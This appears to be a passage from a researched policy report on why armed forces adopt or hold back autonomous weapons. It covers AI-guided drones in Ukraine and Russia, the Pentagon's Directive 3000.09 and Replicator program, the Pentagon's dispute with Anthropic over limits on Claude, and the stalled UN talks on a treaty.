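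These errors matter much more for autonomous target selection than for terminal guidance. Losing a tank that a pilot has picked usually wastes a drone, while mistaking a friendly vehicle for a Russian one kills the people inside. One National Guard programmer told Euromaidan Press that systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable at scale.

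Cameras add to the cost because good thermal sensors are expensive and the software needs enough pixels. More computing power adds weight and drains the battery faster, which reduces a drone's range and the explosives it can carry. Neither side wants to put an expensive board in a drone that will be destroyed. These limits have eased for terminal guidance, which can run on cheap hardware, but recognizing unfamiliar objects requires more capable hardware.

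Limited access to chips has slowed autonomous weapons less than one might expect, even in Russia. Bondar identified 705 AI-related components in wrecked Russian drones. American companies had supplied 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, despite sanctions and export controls. Most of the components were ordinary commercial electronics, which are hard to keep out of any country. The controls may have raised prices or caused delays, but they did not stop Russia from building the V2U.

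The history of terminal guidance suggests that practical limits, rather than norms, slowed its adoption. Armies tried it, found it unreliable and chose fiber-optic cable, then adopted terminal guidance on a large scale within months of its improvement. No rule prevented its use at any stage, because a person still chose the target, so this history offers little evidence about whether armies would follow a norm against autonomous target selection.

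Ukraine bans the practice and Russia apparently does not, yet both have used it only on a small scale, which suggests that poor reliability limits its use in both countries. Russia seems to have gone further. This is surprising on purely technical grounds, because Ukraine has the better system for collecting and sharing the battlefield data that developers need to train recognition software. Ukraine's ban may explain some of the difference, as may Russia's greater tolerance for killing civilians by mistake, which is also partly a difference in norms.

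Pressure on the Ukrainian rule is growing. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russia's elite Rubicon drone unit has made killing drone pilots a priority. Software that chose its own targets would let one operator direct several attacks at once from farther away. In early 2026 Walrus expected autonomous weapons to spread over the following 18 months. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, has said that Ukraine must win the race for full autonomy by 2027. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that by late October 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the next year.

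## The United States: weapons policy, procurement and the dispute with Anthropic

Ukraine contracted for nearly 2 million drones in 2024. The Pentagon tried to field several thousand over the two years to August 2025 but apparently managed only hundreds. American forces were under much less pressure, with no front line to hold and plenty of other weapons. But they had far more money than Ukraine, and US policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Possible reasons for the shortfall include the Pentagon's review rules, AI companies' refusal to supply software for autonomous weapons, and ordinary difficulties in building drones and learning to use them.

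### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The central rule of the revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

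The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the human judgment can come before an attack, when someone assesses the situation and decides to send the weapon. The weapon may then select its own targets without a person approving each attack.

The directive's testing standard also requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input from an operator.

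Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. A weapon must go through both stages again if developers change its algorithms or intended targets so much that it no longer matches what officials approved. That could become a burden for recognition software, which developers may need to retrain often.

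Many weapons never need senior approval, as this summary of the main categories shows.

| Weapon | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Mine, or a munition that an operator steers by laser or wire | Outside the directive |
| Drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous: design and testing rules, but no senior approval |
| Supervised system that defends a base, ship or deployed drone from sudden or mass attack | Autonomous, but no senior approval if it targets only objects |
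| Drone that searches an area and selects vehicles or people to attack | Senior approval before development and again before fielding |

A fiber-optic FPV drone seems to belong in the first row and an FPV with terminal guidance in the second. Almost everything Ukraine uses in bulk might therefore not need senior approval in the United States.

Even weapons in the last row are legal if officials approve them. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had earlier co-written the Lawfare comparison with landmines, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision added no major limits. It did add a flow chart and a working group to guide officials through what had been an "amorphous review process." That description suggests that before 2023 some officials may have struggled to find out how to get a weapon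 approved.

Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, and urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers. A congressional provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require notice when the Pentagon issues a waiver.

The number of weapons that have gone through senior review is not public. Some lawmakers may know it, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report to Congress every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review process has rejected weapons or has never received a proposal.

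The directive may already have changed. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, required the defense secretary to update it within 90 days and then review it every year to keep pace with AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The secretary can revise the directive without Congress's consent but must notify the defense committees within 30 days and explain the reasons.

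CSIS wants the update to treat the whole chain of software involved in an attack as a weapon, not just the drone or missile at the end, while a writer for Just Security prefers to tighten the existing definitions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the order came as the Pentagon was pushing AI into large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. In July a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

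### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable," meaning cheap enough to lose. Hicks had approved the revised directive seven months earlier, so she presumably did not expect it to block Replicator. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that the program faced immense technological and personnel challenges.

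Shortly after the deadline, DefenseScoop (2025) reported that current and former officials put deliveries so far in the hundreds. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Maher (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the program until a few months earlier, gave the same range and said the program had been on track when he left. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon had contracted for thousands more.

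The exact number of drones fielded is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the public estimates may not be independent of each other. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* attributes its figure of "hundreds" to a single former defense official, who may well be Allen. In June 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the program had made "enormous strides" toward fielding thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft. That is compatible with having fielded hundreds, because the strides could consist of signed contracts. This report counts a drone as adopted only once a unit has it.

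In 2024, Ukraine contracted for an average of about 5,500 drones a day. Even 900 Replicator deliveries in two years would have equaled only about four hours of Ukrainian orders, though the comparison is unfair to Replicator because it also covered systems for use at sea.

The reported reasons for the shortfall are mostly practical. Responsible Statecraft describes serious technical problems with the systems and says their costs remain unclear. Shephard Media's *What's next for the Pentagon after the Replicator programme?* reports that industry and military experts at a Brookings Institution webinar in August 2025 raised problems with integration and doctrine, and the need to prepare troops better to operate robotic systems. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, draw mainly management lessons from the program, about setting goals, aligning incentives and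 learning from feedback.

Replicator's public totals do not show how many of the delivered drones can select their own targets. The Pentagon often uses "autonomous" for drones that fly themselves, even if a person picks the target. Replicator is therefore good evidence of how fast the United States can field drones, but weak evidence of how fast it is adopting autonomous weapons.

Supporters told The Washington Times that the program's real achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. Even so, Hegseth reorganized the work three times in about 13 months. In August 2025 he moved the resources of Replicator's second phase, which dealt with defenses against small drones, to a new task force. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that by early July 2026 he had ordered the Pentagon to put a single manager in charge of unmanned systems for both attack and defense. On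 September 30 he announced a military command for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to start work by October 1, 2027. Vincent (2026) obtained the schedule, which two officials issued on November 30, and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials planned to direct the armed services on careers in robotics by December 4, discuss new purchasing powers with Congress by the end of the year and send President Trump a nominee for commander by January 7. Congress must pass a law to create a command of this kind, but the officials wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if it does not act.

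According to Vincent, the new command is part of a strategy to overcome technical and structural obstacles to using cheap drones on a large scale. More than three years after Replicator began, the Pentagon was still working out what a career in military robotics should look like. Some drones have reached the field in the meantime, including a squadron of LUCAS one-way attack drones that the US command for the Middle East deployed in late 2025.

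### What Anthropic refused and why

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks). US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

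In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Meanwhile Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was trading draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

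Amodei's main argument on weapons, which he made to Michael, was that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. On January 15 he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. The Congressional Research Service quotes him as saying publicly that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

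He also appealed to principle. In a January essay, he called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism." On February 26 he said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. In court, the company said dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values."

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons seems to have rested mostly on reliability, while its objection to surveillance rested more on principle. Anthropic called autonomous weapons potentially critical to national defense, which it probably wouldn't have done if it thought them wrong in themselves. It had a reason to present a moral objection as a technical one, because it was trying to keep a military customer. But Amodei gave the same account in private emails and in public, and the reliability argument would weaken as Anthropic's models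 improved, so it would be a poor argument for a company hoping to refuse forever.

The question of who should decide when the software was ready was more a matter of principle. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He called the company's concerns "understandable" but objected to giving a supplier "veto power." That objection was the Pentagon's strongest argument. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack, and the Pentagon has its own procedure for testing autonomous weapons.

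Anthropic also had reason to want the limit in a contract. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, and a defense secretary can rewrite it, so a promise to obey the law would not commit the Pentagon to its current standards.

### What the government did

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

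At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

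Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and said the company had become increasingly hostile in the press. Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under one of the two laws. The undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier. By then the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model Mythos, according to news reports cited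 in her order.

The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government on the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation over one judge's dissent, with the majority finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

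That decision leaves the Pentagon free to exclude Claude. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that companies could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

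OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon punishing Anthropic, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's reported safeguards as "safety theater." Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. He was bargaining at the time, but OpenAI's quick agreement suggests that he had alternatives.

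### Which obstacle caused the most delay

Anthropic's refusal probably caused the least delay. The dispute began in the fall of 2025, after Replicator had missed its deadline. The company's terms had barred autonomous warfare before then, but the Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use Claude or any other leading AI model in autonomous weapons. The drones in Ukraine also use small recognition programs rather than large language models. The punishment may have caused more delay than the refusal, because the Pentagon told its offices on March 5 to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

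A refusal could still matter later if armed forces want language models to coordinate large groups of drones and several leading companies refuse together. So far one company has refused, and the government's response has shown the others that they could be penalized for doing the same.

The effect of the review rules is harder to judge. The United States has been slow to field large numbers of even piloted and semi-autonomous drones, which don't need senior approval. This suggests that production, integration and training are larger causes of delay than the approval requirement for drones in general.

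The comparison is less informative about drones that select their own targets, the only ones that require senior review. Developers may keep a person in control of targeting to avoid two rounds of approval. But the Air Force insisted on adding an operator to LOCAAS years before the directive existed, so officials have made that choice without the rule.

The directive's effect can also be hard to separate from that of weak software. AI-assisted drones that miss tanks in Ukrainian tests would struggle to pass an American test against an enemy who adapts. If officials formally rejected such a drone under the directive, the underlying cause would be its unreliable software, and a commander not bound by the directive might reject it too.

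Production and training problems therefore explain most of the known American delay, though unreliable software is also an obstacle to autonomous target selection. If the Autonomous Warfare Command succeeds and units have thousands of drones, trained operators and software that passes its tests, practical limits would be a much less plausible explanation for any further wait for senior approval.

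## The attempt to ban autonomous weapons at the United Nations

A defense secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons without Congress's approval. A treaty would be harder to undo, and by November 2026 more than 100 states were pushing for one. That month the members of the CCW, the UN convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating one. They agreed only to write a document that may not be legally binding.

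### Thirteen years of talks

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) took up the subject the same year. Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and members then set up a Group of Governmental Experts that any of them could attend. The political scientists Bode and Huelss (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the group's first meeting was postponed twice for lack of money. When the group met in November 2017, 22 countries wanted a ban, but they included none of the main developers of autonomous weapons.

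Supporters have since settled on a proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban weapons whose behavior their users cannot predict and weapons that target people. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* argues that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will hit. Under this plan, navies could presumably keep their missile defenses. The plan would restrict drones that hunt tanks and ban drones that hunt soldiers.

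In 2023 the CCW's member countries told its experts to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument," without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair drafted a text and revised it session by session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025, 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and that a year later more than 70 did.

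The experts adopted their elements by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article based on the conference documents, the elements cover weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing, so most terminal guidance would fall outside them. Under the elements, responsibility cannot pass to a machine, and states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible.

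The Red Cross objected that this mostly restated general principles of existing law. The experts had not agreed on what to prohibit, and the text left out even a ban on unpredictable weapons, despite broad support for one.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a single objector cannot block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. On October 29, 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, which had supported the 2023 resolution, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus.

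### How the proposal lost its force

Three plans circulated before the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the fastest one, with 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A more moderate proposal, which a clear majority backed early in the week, set a deadline of 2028 and 15 days of meetings a year. The United States proposed five more years of work on a nonbinding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

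The conference lost time before it reached any of them. In 2024, Russia had refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless members restricted observers, so members had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Diplomats expected a similar fight in 2026 over the European Union's right to speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, November 16, and members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

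Løvold reconstructed how the main proposal changed over the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion | What supporters lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Agreement on the task and on the result |
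| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where appropriate" | The emphasis on new rules |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A fully binding text |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
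| About 2:00 a.m. Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise that part of it would be binding |
| By 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate," and any mention of prohibitions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. By 2 a.m. the text no longer promised a treaty, and Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions." The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian.

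The verb in the CCW mandate probably matters less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee produced a treaty. But its mandate specified a convention as the goal, whereas the CCW mandate specifies only an instrument.

The adopted document gives the experts ten days of meetings a year in 2027 and 2028. They are to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states follow it, and whether states need to codify or develop it. Their 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts must adopt the report by consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too.

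Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward," according to the legal news site Jurist. The experts must now write the instrument itself, while their last mandate covered only its elements. The United States did not get everything it had asked for, which was a document that was nonbinding from the start and three more years to finish it. Whether the instrument will be legally binding remains unsettled because the consensus rule let either side block a decision. The delay favors opponents of a binding instrument, since armed forces can go on developing the weapons in the meantime.

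### Who wanted what, and why

Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. It also has a military reason to resist a treaty. If Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia has already used a drone that chooses its own targets.

The United States gave more specific reasons in a paper of November 4. It argued that states can revise a nonbinding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once instead of waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown that new legal limits were necessary. The point about ratification is fair, since the United States did not ratify the 1995 laser protocol until 2009. But governments can also easily abandon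 a nonbinding document. American policy on antipersonnel mines, which no treaty fixed in place, has changed four times since 2014.

Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). An Israeli company has sold the Harpy, an autonomous weapon, since around 1990, so Israel would be negotiating over weapons it already makes and exports.

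China's position is less clear. In 2016 it said it supported a binding protocol modeled on the laser ban, but it did not define the weapons it had in mind. A Chinese paper in 2022 proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, a category that covered only weapons nobody could stop once they had started, which few armies would want. China abstained in October 2026, which kept it out of the objectors without committing it to anything.

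Ukraine did not vote against the October resolution, and Løvold names Russia and the United States as the objectors on the last night. A treaty would still be awkward for Ukraine. Its Defense Ministry bans fully autonomous operation but could quickly drop the ban if Russia gained an advantage. If Ukraine joined a protocol and Russia stayed out, only Ukraine would give up that option.

In 2024 Japan's government said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate without any human involvement, but it preferred "effective rules" to binding ones and wanted every state with advanced technology to take part. 日本時事新聞 defends that position, arguing that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbors'.

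The majority held that the existing rules were not written for targeting decisions by machines. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of supporters at 98, but according to Jurist that figure includes states that are only open to negotiating. In October, France, Germany and Italy, which all have large arms industries, had joined 47 other states in calling for a strict mandate to negotiate. This suggests that some states with something to lose want a treaty, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they could expect Russia to block the mandate and so risked little by supporting it.

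### The norm outside treaties

Price judges norms by how states justify their actions. Iraq and Syria denied using gas, but the United States openly argues that autonomy can protect civilians, so by this test a norm against autonomous target selection is at an early stage. The comparison is a little unfair to the American argument, which could prove true if recognition software becomes more accurate than frightened soldiers. Ukraine's silence about the 2024 trial near Bakhmut is better evidence for a norm, because a government that saw nothing wrong with the trial might have advertised it.

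A narrower standard, that people must remain responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, has wider support. Even Russia and the United States accepted it in September. But it restricts them little, because a commander can take responsibility for launching a weapon and still let its software choose the targets. The Pentagon's directive allows roughly this.

### What the public thinks

Campaigners often appeal to public conscience, so it matters whether the public shares their objection. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale. Three were lethal and three were not, and within each set the human role shrank from one use to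 the next. The mildest use was analyzing satellite images to find supply routes, and at the other extreme was a defense system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention."

That last use received the least support in all nine countries. People also preferred nonlethal uses to lethal ones, and their support fell as automation rose.

The strongest predictor of support across all six uses was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system, but this objection was only weakly related to their view of military AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more. They suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a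 strategic necessity. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive.

The survey shows that people object to fully autonomous killing, but it is less clear how firmly, because a use can rank last and still be acceptable to many people. The survey also had only one question about each of the six uses, and respondents may have taken "defense system" to mean something closer to a missile shield than a drone hunting soldiers. It did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where the issue is least hypothetical.

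Experiments suggest that public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. In a 2016 study, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on Americans, varying what respondents read about the weapons before giving an opinion. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use them when doing so would protect American troops. Earlier polls had found broad opposition, but they had asked about the weapons without any such context.

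A later study by Horowitz and Maxey, which Jungherr and colleagues cite, found two kinds of opposition. Some people object on moral grounds to removing humans from decisions about life and death, while others object because they expect bad results. Better software could change the second group's minds, so part of today's public opposition depends on the same unreliability that makes officers hesitate. Horowitz's two conditions, an enemy with the same weapon and soldiers' lives at stake, are both met in Ukraine.

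### Bode and Huelss: practice makes norms too

Bode and Huelss think armed forces create norms by developing, testing and using weapons, usually without public discussion. In their view, this is as much a part of how norms form as the debate that most accounts start with, in which campaigners argue that something is wrong, governments come to agree, and a rule follows.

Bode and Huelss distinguish two kinds of norm. A fundamental norm concerns what is morally right, such as sparing civilians. A procedural norm concerns what works well inside an organization, such as reacting quickly. Autonomous weapons do badly by the first standard and well by the second, since they can react faster than people and operate for longer. Officers therefore have a professional reason to take people out of immediate decisions. As this becomes routine, it changes how much human control they consider appropriate.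 When the two kinds of norm conflict, Bode and Huelss expect the fundamental norm to give way or adapt.

*Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* cites American drone strikes as an earlier example of practice shaping norms: the military came to prefer drones because they suited its procedures, and their use then shaped ideas about when force is acceptable. Definitions can also shape norms. In 2017 Britain's Defence Ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for machines capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction." No such weapon existed, so Britain could promise not to develop autonomous weapons and still build ones that select their own targets. The paper warns that people will probably keep some control over attacks, but that this control may be formal rather than meaningful.

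A Ukrainian soldier whose software marks targets he might not see himself follows the ministry's rule if he approves the marked target. After enough such attacks, Ukrainian crews may take human control to mean just approving a square on a screen, although no minister or parliament chose that definition.

This makes practical and normative causes harder to separate. Suppose a commander stops requiring approval for each attack because jamming keeps cutting the link. Two years later, a new pilot in the unit learns to attack without approval as the correct way to fly, and an officer who insists on approving each target seems slow, or careless with the lives of the infantry waiting for support. A practical response has become a norm that favors using the weapon. Practical limits can also protect the moral objection, because few soldiers get used to autonomous target selection as long as poor software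 keeps it rare.

One objection is that Bode and Huelss stretch the word "norm" too far. If a preference for speed counts as a norm, so does almost any practical reason, and the claim that norms drive adoption can never be wrong. Their own distinction can resolve this if a standard counts as a norm when people follow it even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and as a practical cause when they follow it only while it helps them win. The commander's decision and the pilot's habit would then both be practical at first. The habit would become a norm only if pilots kept to it after a reliable link would let someone check the target.

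Routine use doesn't always lead to acceptance. Armies laid antipersonnel mines for decades before most states banned them, and campaigners built their case on the harm those mines had done. Every major navy broke the rule against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning in the Second World War, yet the judges at Nuremberg still treated it as law. In 1977, a generation after the bombing of Germany and Japan, states agreed to a treaty that prohibits treating a whole city as a single target.

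In those cases, however, people could see what had caused the harm. A farmer who loses a leg in a field knows that a mine did it. If software targets the wrong truck, the survivors may never learn whether a person or the software made the mistake, so campaigners will have far fewer cases to show governments.

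## Which explanation predicts the pace of adoption better

Practical limits predict the pace of adoption better than norms do. Norms are more useful for explaining why some states gave up a weapon altogether. The table below applies the same four questions to each case. A dash means the question doesn't apply, usually because nobody was holding back or there was no practical fault to fix.

| Case | Better than the alternative? | Refused on moral or legal grounds? | Restraint held as value rose? | Came back once fixed? |
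|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, major powers | Rarely | None documented | Mostly | Untested |
| Blinding lasers | Slightly | Yes, mixed grounds | Untested | Not so far |
| Antipersonnel mines, treaty members | On some borders | None documented | Often not | – |
| Cluster munitions, treaty members | When shells run short | None documented | Mostly | – |
| Submarine attacks without warning | Yes | None documented | No | – |
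| Bombing of cities | Disputed | No, feared reprisal | No | – |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | Not after 1991 | None documented | – | Yes |
| LOCAAS | Doubtful | Unease only | – | In trials |
| SWORDS | No | No, safety | – | In Ukraine |
| LS3 | No | None documented | – | In Ukraine |
| Uran-9 | No | None documented | – | Smaller robots |
| Terminal guidance | Since about 2025 | None documented | – | Yes |
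| Autonomous target selection, Ukraine | Rarely yet | Ban, no known refusal | Untested | Untested |

Blinding lasers are the only case where civilian leaders stopped a weapon that an armed service wanted, probably in part because of stigma. The lack of other refusals is only weak evidence that norms don't slow adoption.

The last column is better evidence for practical causes. Each machine that armed forces shelved for a practical fault has come back in some form, though LOCAAS only in trials. Usually a different army with a greater need revived the idea, so the delays depended on more than engineering.

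Norms do best at explaining restraint. Most states kept refusing gas and cluster munitions even when those weapons might have helped them. But restraint usually gave way where a weapon's value rose most. Legro's comparison also showed that a strong rule could fail before a weaker one.

### Whether, how fast and for which tasks

A theory can correctly predict whether armies will adopt a weapon without predicting how fast. If practical considerations determine adoption, every army that would gain from a weapon should eventually adopt it. If norms do, some armies should renounce it permanently, even if it would help them. The evidence on whether armies adopt is mixed. Most members of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines have stayed in it, but the states that left were among those with the most to gain from mines.

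If practical limits set the pace, adoption should be slow until the weapon beats the alternative, then rise rapidly. If norms set the pace, adoption should be steadier, with slowdowns after a scandal or a new treaty. Terminal guidance followed the first pattern, spreading within months of becoming reliable. International opinion hardly moved in those years, judging by UN votes on autonomous weapons. Those votes mainly concern weapons that choose their own targets, so they are only a rough measure of attitudes to terminal guidance.

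Comparing countries also shows that rules do not set the pace of adoption. Ukraine is far ahead of the United States in putting AI into cheap attack drones, even though Ukraine's Defense Ministry bans fully autonomous operation and American policy allows autonomous weapons after review. Ukraine is ahead because it is fighting a war in which jamming defeats ordinary drones.

Norms might still determine which tasks armies hand over to software. This is harder to test, because the tasks people find most objectionable also tend to be the ones software does worst.

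### How often limits on weapons have worked

An appendix to Scharre and Lamberth's study for CNAS lists 44 historical attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. These attempts can be grouped by outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share of the 41 known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | 39% |
| Largely successful | 9 | 22% |
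| Mixed | 4 | 10% |
| Short-lived or later collapsed | 6 | 15% |
| Failed | 6 | 15% |
| Unknown | 3 | – |

About 61% of the attempts with a known outcome were at least largely successful, but that figure is a poor predictor of whether a limit on autonomous weapons would succeed.

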